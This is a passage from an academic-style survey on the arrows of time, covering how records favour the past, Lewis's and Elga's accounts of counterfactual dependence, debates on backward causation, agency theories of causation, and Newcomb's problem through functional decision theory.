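The ready state does not need to have low entropy either. Suppose someone enters a cave and finds stones from the roof spelling "Help!" on the floor. She infers that an English speaker has been there because she assumes the stones originally lay scattered at random. Far more arrangements of stones look random than spell a word, so the ready state here has higher entropy than the record.

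This example fits the definition only if we treat all the random-looking arrangements as a single state. Condition 3 requires the memory to have been in one known state, and the exact positions of the stones were unknown. At a coarse enough level of detail, though, "scattered" is as definite a state as "blank", and the visitor only needs to be confident that the stones were scattered before anyone moved them.

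Wolpert and Kipper think human memory is probably Type 3 as well, though they acknowledge that scientists know little about how brains physically store information. One reason they give is that human memory provides information only about the past, and Type 3 is the only type they know of with that limitation. They have not shown that their three types are the only possible ones, which weakens this argument. Another reason is that people can remember particular events in great detail, much as photographs and books record them.

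Science depends on such memories too. Wolpert and colleagues point out that we cannot learn anything about a law of nature from an experiment's result unless we also know how the experiment was set up. A law relates what happens at different times, but we can examine only what exists now, so we rely on records of the set-up. In their terms, assuming that these records are reliable means assuming that we have a Type 3 memory of the set-up.

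### A counter between two gas chambers

Mlodinow and Brun (2013), in *On the Relation between the Psychological and Thermodynamic Arrows of Time*, ask whether a memory could record the future if its workings were completely reversible. They imagine a sealed box with two chambers joined by a narrow gap. A small turnstile in the gap moves one position each time a particle passes through. Its reading goes up by one when a particle crosses to the right and down by one when a particle crosses to the left. Nothing else affects the particles, and there is no friction.

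Suppose that at 11:59 all 100 particles are on the left and the counter is at 0. At noon 25 of them are on the right and the counter is at 25, and at one o'clock both numbers are 48. Someone who looks at the counter at noon, knowing that it started at 0, can work out how many particles have crossed:

25 − 0 = 25

Someone who looks at it at noon, knowing that it *will* be at 48 at one o'clock, can work out how many more are going to cross:

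48 − 25 = 23

Mlodinow and Brun consider it naive to object that nobody at noon knows what the counter will show at one o'clock. The objection assumes that the future "hasn't happened yet", but the reversible laws don't give either direction of time that status. Mlodinow and Brun look for the difference between past and future in what a memory must be able to do.

Mlodinow and Brun require that a memory be able to record more than one thing, which they call *generality*. This excludes matches that exist only because someone has fine-tuned one system to fit the other. A camera chip that worked for only one exact scene, and had to be replaced whenever a leaf moved, would not be a memory. Similarly, an engineer could calculate in advance how the particles will move and program a separate display to show the right number at every moment. The display would match the particles without being connected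 to them. If anyone moved a single particle slightly, the display would soon be wrong, while the turnstile's count would still be right.

They then apply the principle to the two ways of reading the counter. Suppose we shift all the particles a little in the state at 11:59, keeping them on the left and the counter at 0. From almost any such state, the particles spread out much as before. Perhaps 27 cross by noon instead of 25, and the counter shows 27.

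The same test at one o'clock keeps 48 particles on the right and the counter at 48, shifts the particles slightly, and follows the motion *backwards*. The original particles would go back to the left-hand chamber, but only because of their exact positions and velocities. After almost any change, however small, the particles stay roughly evenly divided on the way back to noon and before. Mlodinow and Brun conclude that the counter is not a memory of the future, because the future reading fits only one exact configuration.

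The turnstile still counts correctly in these altered histories. If one of them has 51 particles on the right at noon, the counter shows 51 then, and 48 − 51 = −3 is the correct net number of crossings over the next hour. The change removes the rise in entropy but keeps the link between the counter and the particles.

Mlodinow and Brun acknowledge that generality alone allows someone to fix the counter's reading at either end, and that ruling out the later one takes another requirement, which they call *thermodynamic robustness*. Small changes to the exact state must not destroy the direction in which entropy rises. They defend this requirement by saying that, without a rise in entropy, there would be no way to tell which direction is the future.

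Wolpert and Kipper object that if a memory has to follow the rise in entropy by definition, the fact that memories do so no longer needs explaining. They also complain that Mlodinow and Brun present no proofs, and that their definition excludes computer memories that work in both directions. They do not criticize the principle against fine-tuning. Wolpert and Kipper's own definitions refer only to probabilities, and they bring in the second law afterwards, when they ask how real systems meet the conditions.

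The two sides of the debate partly mean different things by computer memory. Mlodinow and Brun discuss a bit that stores the voltage someone applied to it earlier, which is a memory only of the past, while Wolpert and Kipper discuss what someone can work out from a bit if they also know the program. Mlodinow and Brun accept that the present can be informative about the future, but they call this "anticipation". In the gas, the difference in particle numbers between the two sides fell from 100 to 50 in the first minute, so we would expect it to be about 25 a minute later. The actual number will differ somewhat by chance, and the forecast gets less reliable the further ahead it goes, but the counter's record of past crossings remains exact. For the same reason, Mlodinow and Brun say, we know many details of Julius Caesar's last day but can't predict the days of today's most famous people.

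### Does preparing a memory have to produce entropy?

The turnstile was meant as an alternative to an older explanation of why memory has the same direction in time as rising entropy. The older explanation relied on the physicist Rolf Landauer's principle that erasing information releases a minimum amount of heat. If a bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, resetting it to 0 lowers its entropy by k ln 2, so the entropy of the surroundings has to rise by at least that much. At room temperature this means releasing about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. Several physicists, including Stephen Hawking, argued that any realistic memory has to be able to erase its contents, and that this ties it to the direction in which entropy rises.

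Mlodinow and Brun show that a memory doesn't have to start with all its bits at zero. Suppose it starts as 0110 and the message to store is 1010. The computer compares the two bit by bit, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ, which gives 1100. This step is reversible, since anyone who knows the starting state can compare 1100 with 0110 in the same way and get back 1010.

This removes the need to wipe the memory, but we still need to know its starting state. If the starting bits were random and nobody kept a copy, 1100 would provide no information about the message, since every message would be equally likely to have produced it. If somebody did keep a copy, that copy is another memory, and we need to know its starting state too. Albert's regress of ready states therefore returns, even though no step in storing the message has produced any entropy.

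For Wolpert and Kipper, the regress ends with a process like the tide or the wiping of a drive, which leads to the same known state from almost any starting point. In their discussion of film, they say that this process must increase total entropy. Ebtekar and Hutter disagree, citing the physicist Charles Bennett's work on reversible computing. Bennett showed that a memory can in principle be reset without increasing total entropy, because the surroundings gain exactly as much entropy as the memory loses. Landauer's principle permits this, since it requires only that the entropy go somewhere else.

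Ebtekar and Hutter also think it unremarkable that resetting a memory produces entropy in practice, since nearly every real process does. Instead, they derive the restriction of records to the past from causal structure.

Wolpert and Kipper do not answer Bennett directly. They say that older work on the thermodynamics of computing, including a 1992 paper by Wolpert that they build on, misunderstood how logical irreversibility relates to physical irreversibility, and that their new argument does not depend on the mistake. The definition of a Type 3 memory does not require any increase in entropy, so Bennett's result affects neither the definition nor the theorem. But it causes difficulty for the claim that preparing a memory *must* increase entropy, and so for using that increase to explain why film records only the past.

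They can fall back on the more modest claim that, in practice, a memory can do without the second law only if its user either knows in detail everything around it that affects its behaviour or accepts a large loss of accuracy. This seems plausible for beaches and film, but they don't prove it.

*What can we learn about physical laws...* argues that physics can conclude "not much" from the fact that people remember the past and never the future. It describes a model memory governed entirely by deterministic, reversible laws, and concludes that this one-sidedness does not require any essentially thermodynamic process. *Noisy Records* argues that reversible memories made of single particles could not work as records. Anything that stores information is exposed to stray disturbances, and a record has to survive them. A photograph survives because its image is spread over a huge number of grains,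 so damage to a few makes no difference. According to the paper, reversible operations on single particles cannot provide this redundancy. The same problem would defeat Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that lowers the entropy of a gas by tracking and sorting individual molecules. If this is right, records are linked to thermodynamics through the need to withstand noise, not through the preparation of a blank state.

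*Noisy Records* also questions whether every record needs a ready state. The cosmic microwave background, faint radiation left over from the early universe, is one of the best records of the Big Bang. Yet it is hard to say what its ready state would be, because its photons did not exist before the Big Bang and so had no earlier motion for the Big Bang to disturb. Physicists can use the radiation as a record because they can tell it apart from starlight and trace it back to its origin.

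## A cracked egg and a pressed button: why actions change only what comes later

Records explain how people know about the past, but not why they can't change it. Lewis's *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979) approaches this question through counterfactuals, statements of the form "if A had happened, C would have happened". If Lewis were typing different words today, the page would have different words on it tomorrow. It is much harder to say anything clearly true about how yesterday would have been different.

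People do sometimes reason backwards in this way. Suppose Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious. We could conclude that if Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel, so we could also reason that if he did ask, there must have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis calls the second kind of reasoning "back-tracking". He accepts it in special contexts, but thinks people normally hold the past fixed and suppose that Jim somehow overcame his pride. He suggests that when we call the future open and the past fixed, we mean only that the future would vary with what we do now and the past would not.

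The simplest way to get this result is to adopt a rule that keeps the past as it was, changes the present, and lets the laws run forwards. Lewis objects that such a rule would exclude time travel and backward causation by definition. Fernandes points out in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals* that a method that never mentions past or future has another advantage. If its results are still asymmetric in time, the asymmetry seems to come from the world and not from the method.

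### Nixon's button

Lewis's own method compares possible worlds. The counterfactual "if A were true, C would be true" holds if some world where A and C are both true is more similar to the actual world than any world where A is true without C. The philosopher Kit Fine objected that this gets an obvious case wrong. If President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. But a world where he presses it and a fault stops the missiles is far more like ours than a world after a nuclear war, so Lewis's method would make that counterfactual false.

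Lewis replies by working out which similarities should count. He assumes that the laws are deterministic and the launch system is faultless, and considers four worlds in which Nixon presses the button:

| World | What happens | How it compares with ours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, he presses the button, and war follows | One small miracle; the past matches exactly until just before the press |
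| 2 | Nixon presses the button without any violation of the laws | No miracle, but no exact match at any time |
| 3 | As in world 1, but the signal vanishes on its way to the rockets | Two small miracles; the future is similar but never matches exactly |
| 4 | As in world 1, but the signal and every trace of the press vanish | One small and one enormous miracle; the future soon matches exactly |

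A "miracle" here is an event that violates the laws of our world. World 3 differs from ours in details such as Nixon's fingerprint on the button, the click on a tape recording and the slightly warmer wire.

World 1 has to count as the most similar if Fine's counterfactual is to come out true. Lewis reasons back from this to a ranking:

1. Avoid big, widespread and varied violations of law.
2. Make the region of exact match as large as possible.
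3. Avoid even small, local violations.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity.

The ranking treats past and future alike. The asymmetry comes from the size of the miracles required. A small one is enough to make a world diverge from our history, but Lewis claims that only a huge one could make it match our history again.

He explains this by *overdetermination*. A determinant of an event is a minimal set of conditions at some other time that, given the laws, guarantees the event. Lewis thinks events usually have few determinants beforehand but many afterwards, because they leave so many traces. In our world, countless later facts each guarantee that Nixon did not press the button, and a world that rejoins ours after he presses it has to break all those links. Lewis compares this to a wave spreading out from a point, where each small piece of the wave determines what happened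 at the source. The reverse process, a wave closing in on a point, obeys the laws equally well but never occurs. He regretted not knowing how to connect any of this with entropy.

### Gretta's egg

The connection with entropy undermines Lewis's claim about miracles. In an example from Elga's *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* (2001), Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00, and by 8:05 it has cooked. On Lewis's view, a small miracle just before 8:00 could have made her put the egg back in the fridge. Elga asks whether a small miracle at 8:05 could also produce a history in which she never cracked it.

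Elga starts by reversing the velocity of every particle at 8:05, so the laws play the last five minutes backwards. The egg uncooks, while vibrations in the pan and waves in the air converge on it and throw it back up into its shell. The microstates of a cooked egg that lead to anything like this are very rare and scattered in tiny specks and thin strands, so nearly all nearby microstates lead to an egg that just sits there. Elga infers that moving a few molecules in the pan would spoil the process, because they would hit their neighbours slightly differently, the disturbance would spread, and the waves would never form.

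Suppose we make the same small change to the original state at 8:05 and run the laws backwards from there. The egg stays in the pan and, going further back, gets colder and then rots. In the usual order, it began as a puddle of rotten slime, became fresh, and warmed up, and no one ever cracked it. This world matches ours exactly after 8:05 and needs only one small miracle, so Lewis's ranking gives no reason to prefer the world where the miracle comes before 8:00. His method therefore can't show that the past would have been the same if Gretta had not cracked the egg.

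The faulty premise in Lewis's argument is that if Gretta had never cracked the egg, there would be no traces of her doing so just before the miracle. The miracle would then have to produce her memory, the egg in the pan and a neighbour's video all at once. In Elga's world, these traces already exist before the miracle and are all false. They formed lawfully, through what looks like an incredible coincidence in how particles moved. So the traces of an event, even together with the laws, do not guarantee that it happened, which removes the overdetermination Lewis relied on. Loewer adds that under deterministic laws like Newton's, the condition at another time that is both necessary and sufficient for a local event is typically spread over a large region, far larger than a fingerprint.

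Elga's argument requires the parts of a system to interact strongly enough for a disturbance to spread, as they do when milk mixes into coffee or a glass shatters. He makes it plausible that a small enough change exists but does not calculate one for the egg.

The Past Hypothesis excludes Elga's world, which starts with high entropy. Loewer therefore considers counting the hypothesis as a law in Lewis's ranking of worlds. He doubts this is enough, because there may still be a few worlds that start with low entropy and in which Nixon presses the button but, by a freak accident, leaves no trace. A second small miracle could then make such a world match ours again. Loewer can't prove these worlds exist, but even one, however improbable, would make Fine's counterfactual false, because Lewis's method takes no account of probability.

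### Causal handles

The alternative that Albert, Loewer and Douglas Kutach developed uses probabilities. In *Time and Chance*, Albert introduces the idea with billiard balls on a frictionless table. Ball 5 is at rest now, and we know that it was moving ten seconds ago, so it must have hit another ball in between. As long as we hold both facts fixed, no change to the present position or speed of any other ball could alter that conclusion. But a slight change in the speed of ball 12 or the position of ball 2 could affect whether ball 5 is hit in the next ten seconds. Albert says there are many more "causal handles" on the ball's future than on its past.

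In the real world, the Past Hypothesis plays the role of the fact that ball 5 was moving. A small difference in the position of the President's finger, or in other circumstances his left foot, can decide whether a nuclear bomb explodes in two minutes. Neither can decide whether one exploded two minutes ago, because the present contains records of whether it did. Given the Past Hypothesis, those records fix the answer, and only a present with different records would imply a different past.

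Albert doesn't analyse what it means for something to be under a person's direct control. He thinks it makes little difference whether this is the fingers, the muscles, the motor neurons or parts of the brain, since each is a tiny part of the world and none includes all the records of an explosion. He also accepts that the past depends on some things about the present. If all the matter in the universe now formed a giant model of Bozo the Clown, the past would have been very different too.

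Loewer turns this into a formula. "If I were to make decision D at time t, the probability of B would be x" is true if

P(B | M(t) and D(t)) = x

Here M(t) is the macrostate of the whole world, including the person's brain, and the probabilities come from the Mentaculus. Loewer assumes that decisions are too small to show up in the macrostate, so the same macrostate is compatible with several decisions, and that these decisions are equally likely. We can then hold the macrostate fixed and change only the decision.

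Suppose the President's hand is over a working button and there is no crater or fallout anywhere. The probability of an explosion in two minutes is close to 1 if he decides to press the button and close to 0 if he doesn't. The probability that there was an explosion two minutes ago is close to 0 either way.

Under deterministic laws, a different decision now would still require a different *microscopic* past. Loewer accepts this, but says that it gives nobody control over the past, because control requires knowing which past event goes with which decision. Kutach (2010), in *The Asymmetry of Influence*, goes further and argues that we may well influence the past routinely. He uses "influence" for lawful dependence in either direction, so in some senses a photograph of a woman in a hat influences what she wore when she sat for it. But he denies that anyone can use influence on the past to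 advance a goal. In some cases it is too weak or too chaotic, and in others it follows no pattern that people could learn. Often it is ordinary influence on the future described in reverse. In Kutach's view, people who believe that nothing affects the past mistake an asymmetry of *useful* influence for an asymmetry of influence in general.

Loewer can also answer Paul Horwich's complaint about Lewis's ranking that nobody had explained why people would have evolved such a baroque way of thinking. When people make decisions, those whose expectations come close to Loewer's probabilities are more likely to get what they want, and rough generalisations, such as that snow melts on a warm day, are usually close enough.

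### The pianist who loses count

The account relies on records to fix the past, so Mathias Frisch looked for a case in which the only record is the agent's own decision. Stradis (2022) describes his example in *Backward Causation*. A pianist is playing a piece in which a melody comes twice, with a different ending each time. She can't remember whether she has played the melody once or twice, but she knows that she always plays the piece correctly. If she goes on to the first ending, she has almost certainly played the melody once, and if she goes on to the second, twice. If nothing else records the number, her decision seems to give her knowing control over what she did a minute ago.

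Albert replied that this isn't control, because she can't profit from it. Fernandes then devised a case with a reward. A camera films a fly, and a moment later a screen shows where it was. A scientist watching the screen pays a man if the fly passed his face. The man is an expert with a fly swatter, so his swatting is reliable evidence that the fly was there. If the only records are his behaviour and the screen, he can apparently earn the reward by deciding to swat.

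Stradis denies that either example involves backward causation. A pianist can reliably choose the ending that matches what she played only if her brain has stored what she played, and her playing will also have left traces in the air and in the light leaving the window. These records fix how many times she played the melody, whichever ending she chooses. On this view, a pianist who went on to the second ending too early would simply have made a mistake.

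This reply works within Loewer's formula only if the stored trace is large enough to be part of the macrostate. Stradis concedes that backward causation would be likely in a case stipulated to have no other records. But he thinks the people in such a case generally couldn't tell they were in one, because the traces they would have to rule out are too varied and unreliable to check.

### A carp in the Tang dynasty

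Stradis also raises a new difficulty for Albert. As he reconstructs Albert's account, one event causes another if both happened and the second would not have happened without the first. To find out what would have happened, we take the nearest possible microstate without the first event and follow the laws forwards or backwards. Since nobody can do this exactly, we rely on the Mentaculus's probabilities.

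Kutach had already noticed an odd result. Suppose Atlantis existed but left no records, and someone has just kept their fingers still. If they had snapped them, there would still be no records of Atlantis, and the Mentaculus would make it very unlikely that the city had existed. So by keeping their fingers still, they probably caused Atlantis to exist. Albert accepts this and replies that nobody could notice, because without records we would have no reason to believe in Atlantis.

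Stradis objects that the same reasoning applies to every past event that has left no records, and there seem to be countless such events, so backward causation would be everywhere. If a carp splashed in the Yangtze during the Tang dynasty and no trace of it remains, then by this reasoning keeping one's fingers still today probably caused the splash, and so did a leaf falling off a tree.

Stradis answers that the records have not really gone. The splash makes a ripple and attracts a heron. The ripple startles a dragonfly, which flies into the path of a frog. A well-fed frog is very weak evidence of a carp, but each record produces several more, and Stradis argues that together they still make the splash highly probable. He admits that he assumes, without proof, that ordinary events leave several records to begin with.

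Whether the growing number of records makes up for their growing unreliability depends on the rates. Suppose each record is a simple yes or no and leads to two later ones, each of which has a fixed probability of copying it wrongly. If the error rate is 20 per cent, a late record carries only about 36 per cent as much information about the splash as the one it came from. Doubling the number of records can't make up for that loss, and the information eventually disappears. If the error rate is 10 per cent, each new record keeps about 64 per cent, and some information survives indefinitely. Stradis needs information to survive like this, and strong evidence at the start, for practically every minor event in history.

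Loewer's version avoids the problem without this assumption. It compares the probability of Atlantis given two different decisions, and that probability is tiny in both cases. Loewer says that lifting a finger does not change it at all. Albert's version gives the strange result because it compares what actually happened with what would *probably* have happened otherwise.

### Changing the past one particle at a time

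The rise of entropy is only a statistical tendency. In *The Temporal Asymmetry of Influence is Not Statistical*, Adlam (2023) argues that if our inability to influence the past depends on it, we should be able to influence the past a little by manipulating single particles. No experiment has clearly shown such an effect, and quantum mechanics appears to forbid sending signals backwards in time.

Albert, Kutach and Loewer can reply that no experiment could reveal backward influence. To find out whether an intervention had changed a particle's past, experimenters would need a record of what the particle did earlier, and that record would fix the earlier event whatever they did next. Adlam considers this reply coherent but extreme, because it seems to require a whole class of physical processes for which there could never be evidence. She adds that known physics provides many ways to bring about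 future events and none to bring about past ones. Kutach would deny needing hidden processes, since the backward influence he describes comes from the ordinary laws.

Adlam also argues from contradictions. If one device sent a bit forwards in time and another sent it back to where it started, someone could flip the bit before it entered the first device again, and it would have to be both 0 and 1 at the same moment. If only statistics prevented such a loop, there would be some small chance of building one, but a contradiction has no chance of happening. This is a strong argument against devices that can send any message into the past, but it is less clear that it affects Kutach's backward influence, which nobody could use to send a chosen message.

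Her own explanation is a rule she calls "consistent chaining". The output of a process that carries signals forwards in time can serve as input only to other processes that run forwards. Making a decision is such a process, with memories as its input and an action as its output, so the action can affect only what comes after the decision. The rule applies even to a single photon, although Huw Price thinks the asymmetry in that case only reflects the viewpoint of a deliberating agent.

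Adlam bases the rule on the fact that all known processes follow it, and she leaves open whether there are exceptions, for instance where spacetime loops back on itself. The rule also doesn't determine which direction is the future. An agent that remembered what we call the future could influence only what we call the past. Adlam thinks that explaining why agents remember only one direction in time probably does require thermodynamics.

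## Choosing a doughnut to have grown up in Berlin: the deliberating agent's viewpoint

Albert and Loewer explain the limits of influence in terms of the records that fix the past and the universe's initial state. Another tradition starts from the viewpoint of someone making a decision. In *The practical arrow*, Price gives the example of a woman choosing a doughnut. If people from Berlin tend to prefer a certain kind, an admirer who hopes she grew up there can sensibly hope she picks it. But it makes no sense for the woman to pick it *in order to* have grown up in Berlin, even if she has forgotten where she grew up.

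Suppose that 10 per cent of a café's customers grew up in Berlin, and that 60 per cent of these customers order the doughnut, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else. An observer would give a customer who orders it a 40 per cent chance of having grown up in Berlin, and a customer who doesn't about a 5 per cent chance. These figures apply to customers who order according to taste. A woman who orders the doughnut because of its link with Berlin would order it wherever she had grown up. For her, the chance of a Berlin childhood is 10 per cent whether she orders it or not.

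She might notice a craving for the doughnut before she decides. The craving is evidence about her childhood, but she has that evidence whatever she orders. If her childhood affects the order only through the craving, the craving screens off one from the other, and ordering the doughnut gives her no further evidence about her childhood.

### Ramsey on deliberation

In *General Propositions and Causality* (1929), the philosopher Frank Ramsey asked what people mean when they say that the present affects the future but not the past. His answer, which is the central idea here, is that any choice I could make now is irrelevant, *for me*, to what has already happened. To somebody else, or to me tomorrow, the same choice can be a sign of the past. Ramsey wasn't claiming that present events are irrelevant to the probability of past ones, which he called "plainly untrue", as any footprint shows.

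The essay first appeared in Ramsey's *Foundations of Mathematics and Other Logical Essays* (1931). One of its examples is a man who has a cake and thinks it would upset his stomach. To decide whether to eat it, he needs to know how likely he is to be ill *if* he eats it, but not how likely he is to eat it, since that is up to him. He treats his own action, which Ramsey calls "the only ultimate contingency", as the one thing still open, and works out everything else from there.

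Ramsey also considered whether people really have the second law of thermodynamics in mind when they say we can't affect the past. He thought not, because scientists discovered the second law by experience, whereas the claim about the past seems true a priori. But his account describes how choices look to the person making them without explaining why her choice should give her evidence about later events and not about earlier ones.

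### Agent probabilities

In 1993 Peter Menzies and Huw Price developed this idea into a theory of causation. They distinguished an observer's probabilities from *agent probabilities*, those from the viewpoint of someone who is free to bring an event about. In the café, the observer's probabilities of a Berlin childhood are 40 and 5 per cent, and the agent's are 10 and 10. Menzies and Price thought philosophers had overlooked agent probabilities because David Hume's followers treated people only as observers.

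On this theory, one thing causes another if the two stay correlated when an agent controls the first. Price applies the test in both directions. If parents choose to raise a child in Berlin, the child still tends to crave the doughnut later, so the childhood causes the craving. If an experimenter induces the craving in an adult, we no longer have reason to expect that the adult grew up in Berlin, so the craving does not cause the childhood.

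Pearl's do operator gives the same answers, but only if we already know which way the arrows in the causal graph point. Menzies and Price want to explain why the arrows point that way. The philosopher James Woodward, who also defines causes in terms of interventions, objected that their theory makes causation implausibly subjective. In *Causation, Intervention and Agency* (2014), Price replies that the two theories are closer than Woodward believes, though he admits that his own lacks some elements Woodward rightly stresses. He also argues that Woodward's approach can't explain why causes come before effects unless it keeps a link to agents who deliberate before they act.

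*Old Problems for the Agency Theory of Causal Discourse* (2018) raises a different objection, that the connection with agency can't account for all the ways people talk about causes. Earthquakes and exploding stars, for instance, have effects, though nobody can produce either at will. Price allows the agent in his test to be highly idealised, which helps with such cases but moves the theory closer to Woodward's.

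### Effects as future records

Jenann Ismael starts from physics instead in *The Open Universe*. She adopts Albert's combination of laws, probabilities and the Past Hypothesis, and adds only that agents are part of the world they describe. She imagines someone who knows the large-scale state of her surroundings and wonders what to expect if she walks across a beach. The person runs the probabilities forwards from that state and finds that she will leave footprints.

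For Ismael, the effects of an action are the records it will leave. These lie in the future for the same reason that records are about the past, so she calls the asymmetry of influence "the flip side" of the asymmetry of records. Her derivation uses no counterfactuals and assumes no direction of causation.

Ismael also wants to explain why the future seems open to us and not merely unknown. Suppose someone asks a computer whether the answer it is about to display is "no". Whichever answer it displays will be false, although a second computer could answer the question correctly. The first computer fails because displaying its answer changes the fact in question, not because it lacks information. She calls this *interference*. It also occurs when a woman settles on the cautious option, hears her partner say he knew she would, and angrily does the opposite. Interference can also make a prediction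 come true, as when an influential analyst's forecast of a rise in a share price pushes the price up.

Interference has no built-in direction in time. On Ismael's account, its direction comes from rising entropy, because our actions leave their traces in the future. Anything we predict in the future might change in response to the prediction.

### The spectator who never acts

Price thinks this leaves out what makes someone an agent. He borrows the angels who watch over Berlin in Wim Wenders's film *Wings of Desire*. In his version, each angel sits on one person's shoulder and tries to predict what that person will do, but wants nothing and decides nothing. If the angel's predictions unsettle the person in ways the angel can't foresee, so that some of them turn out false, it faces interference but still controls nothing.

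Price then imagines a mind that watches its *own* body in this way. This mind remembers the past, can predict the footprints its body will leave, and knows that its thoughts affect what happens. All the physics in Ismael's derivation applies to it, yet it would have no sense of being in control. Hartle, whose robot Huggett used to discuss memory, coined the term IGUS for an "information gathering and utilising system". Price calls his spectator an IGNUS, because it gathers information without using it.

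He also objects that Ismael explains only half of the asymmetry, because she shows why agents can expect certain results from their actions but not why they can't act for the sake of past events in the same way. An action can be evidence about the past as well as the future. If all we know is that a woman orders the doughnut, we should expect crumbs on her plate afterwards, and we should also think it more likely that she grew up in Berlin.

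According to Price, the difference arises because she deliberates before she acts. Normally, her childhood in Berlin leads to the craving, which leads to the order. If she orders the doughnut for some other reason, her reasoning replaces the craving, and the order no longer depends on where she grew up. Her reasoning doesn't break the link between the order and the crumbs in this way, because she has finished deliberating by then.

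This fills the gap in Ramsey's account, but not in every case. Deliberation has causes too, and a Berlin childhood might affect how a person reasons as well as what she craves. Her decision would then still be evidence of her childhood, at least to a good psychologist. Price himself says that breaking the correlation is important "at least in some cases".

### Intelligent trees and a world in reverse

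If Price is right, beings that never act should have no reason of their own to see causation as running from past to future. Dummett (1964), in *Bringing About the Past*, had argued that they would have one. He imagined intelligent trees that can watch the world and talk to each other but can't intervene in it. The world they watch is like ours with the order of events reversed. A sapling shrinks into a pip, and an apple forms around it from the soil. The apple starts to roll, speeds up, bounces a few times, then leaps up and attaches to a branch.

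The trees could not use earlier events to explain why the apple started to roll. Even if they could follow every molecule in the soil, it would seem an incredible coincidence that each one pushed the apple the right way at the right moment. They would do better to explain events by what comes later, whereas in a world like ours they would explain them by what comes earlier. Dummett concludes that the direction of causation reflects a real difference in nature, which even a mere observer could discover. He accepts that people could only have arrived at their beliefs about causes by starting from their own voluntary actions, and that the trees' concept of cause would differ from ours.

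The trees would learn which direction makes events easier to explain. That direction need not be the one in which an agent has control, as another of Price's examples shows. He imagines agents who act in a virtual world where entropy falls as their own time passes. Such an agent might see the apple rolling towards the tree and block its path. She would deliberate first and see the result afterwards, so she would influence her own future, which lies in the direction of *falling* entropy in the virtual world.

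As with Elga's egg, a small disturbance would probably stop entropy from falling, so the software would have to adjust the virtual world after each intervention. But if the software never altered what she had already seen, she would still influence only what came later for her.

Ismael was at first not convinced that such thought experiments have a point. In *Author Response to Commentaries*, she says that they treat the agent as something plugged into the world from outside, whereas she wants to treat agents as part of physics (Ismael, 2024). Any physical system that gathers and uses information has to take in energy and give off heat, which aligns it with the direction of rising entropy. Evolution also shaped agents to use records. In her view, the connection between the agent's direction in time and entropy's is "physical not conceptual".

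Ismael agrees with Price that observing oneself isn't enough for deliberation. She distinguishes two senses of agency. In the thin sense, even a rock is an agent, because some of what happens is what it does, while the thick sense involves weighing options. She prefers to start with the thin sense and add the rest in steps, because this makes the existence of deliberating agents less mysterious. She also came to see why Price wants to keep the two directions apart. Keeping them separate discourages people from projecting the agent's viewpoint onto the world, and it leaves room for interpretations of quantum mechanics in which influence runs both ways.

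Price has no doubt that our own direction in time reflects that of entropy, so he and Ismael disagree less about physics than about what needs explaining. Ismael's derivation describes what happens after an action. To explain why nobody can choose a childhood, she would still need something like Price's point about when deliberation takes place.

### Newcomb's problem

Dummett found one way in which people naturally try to affect the past. A man hears on the radio that the ship carrying his son sank two hours ago and that there were a few survivors, and he prays that his son did not drown. He is asking God to have saved his son at the time, when God already knew that he would pray, and not to undo a death. Dummett says a similar reason could apply without God, if someone acted so that another person would have known about the action in advance and been influenced by that knowledge.

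One objection is that the prayer must be either useless or unnecessary, since the son has either drowned or survived. Dummett replies that people in wartime London gave the same argument against going to an air-raid shelter, saying that precautions were pointless because a bomb was either going to kill them or it wasn't. Nobody should accept that argument about the future, so anyone who uses it about the past has to say what makes the past different.

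In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick published a puzzle, devised by the physicist William Newcomb, in which a predictor takes over God's role. A woman can take either a closed box alone or the closed box together with an open one containing $1,000. Yesterday the predictor put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected her to take both. Her winnings depend on her choice and on the prediction:

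| Her choice | The predictor expected one box | The predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice people make. People who take one box then win $990,000 on average, and people who take both win $11,000. Under *evidential* decision theory, she should choose the action that would be the best news about her winnings, which is to take one box. This holds as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

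Under *causal* decision theory, she considers only what her choice can bring about. The money is already in the closed box or it isn't. If q is the probability that it is, taking only the closed box has an expected value of q × $1,000,000 and taking both has an expected value of q × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever q is.

People who take one box point out that they end up richer. Allan Gibbard and William Harper answered in 1978 that this shows only that the predictor rewards irrational people. In their view, those who take both boxes never had a chance at a million dollars and took all the money that was available.

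The causal argument for taking both boxes resembles the air-raid shelter argument, because in both, the outcome is supposed to be settled either way. But going to a shelter affects whether a bomb kills you. The causal argument therefore depends on the premise that the choice does not affect the contents of the closed box, which the argument itself cannot establish.

Price's explanation of the doughnut case doesn't carry over to Newcomb's problem. Deliberating about the doughnut breaks its correlation with a Berlin childhood, because that correlation depended on people following their cravings. But Newcomb's predictor is supposed to be right about how people's deliberation will turn out. If it is still right when they choose freely, then by Menzies and Price's test, taking one box brings about the million. A causal decision theorist can answer that a real intervention would replace whatever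 the predictor based its forecast on, so the predictor would no longer be accurate.

### Functional decision theory

Ebtekar and Hutter mention Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Ben Levinstein as defenders of the view that agents should sometimes act as if they could affect the physical past. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares tell an agent to think of her decision as the output of a mathematical function and to ask which output would have the best results if it were the output everywhere that function is computed.

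Two calculators in different cities that both add 2 and 3 show the same number because both depend on the same sum, even though neither sends the other a signal. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Newcomb's predictor is related to the woman in a similar way if it works by modelling how she decides. In their causal graph, arrows run from the output of her decision function to both the prediction and her choice, and they intervene on the output instead of the choice. If they set the output to taking one box, the prediction changes to match and the box is full, so she should take one.

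Functional decision theory does not recommend acting on every correlation. A woman's childhood did not depend on what her way of deciding would recommend years later in a café, so the theory implies, as Price argues, that ordering the doughnut to have grown up in Berlin is senseless.

All sides can agree that no signal travels back to yesterday, but they mean different things by "affect". For a causal decision theorist, the woman affects only what her physical act causes, which excludes the contents of the closed box. For Yudkowsky and Soares, she affects whatever would have been different if her decision function had given another output, and that includes the prediction.

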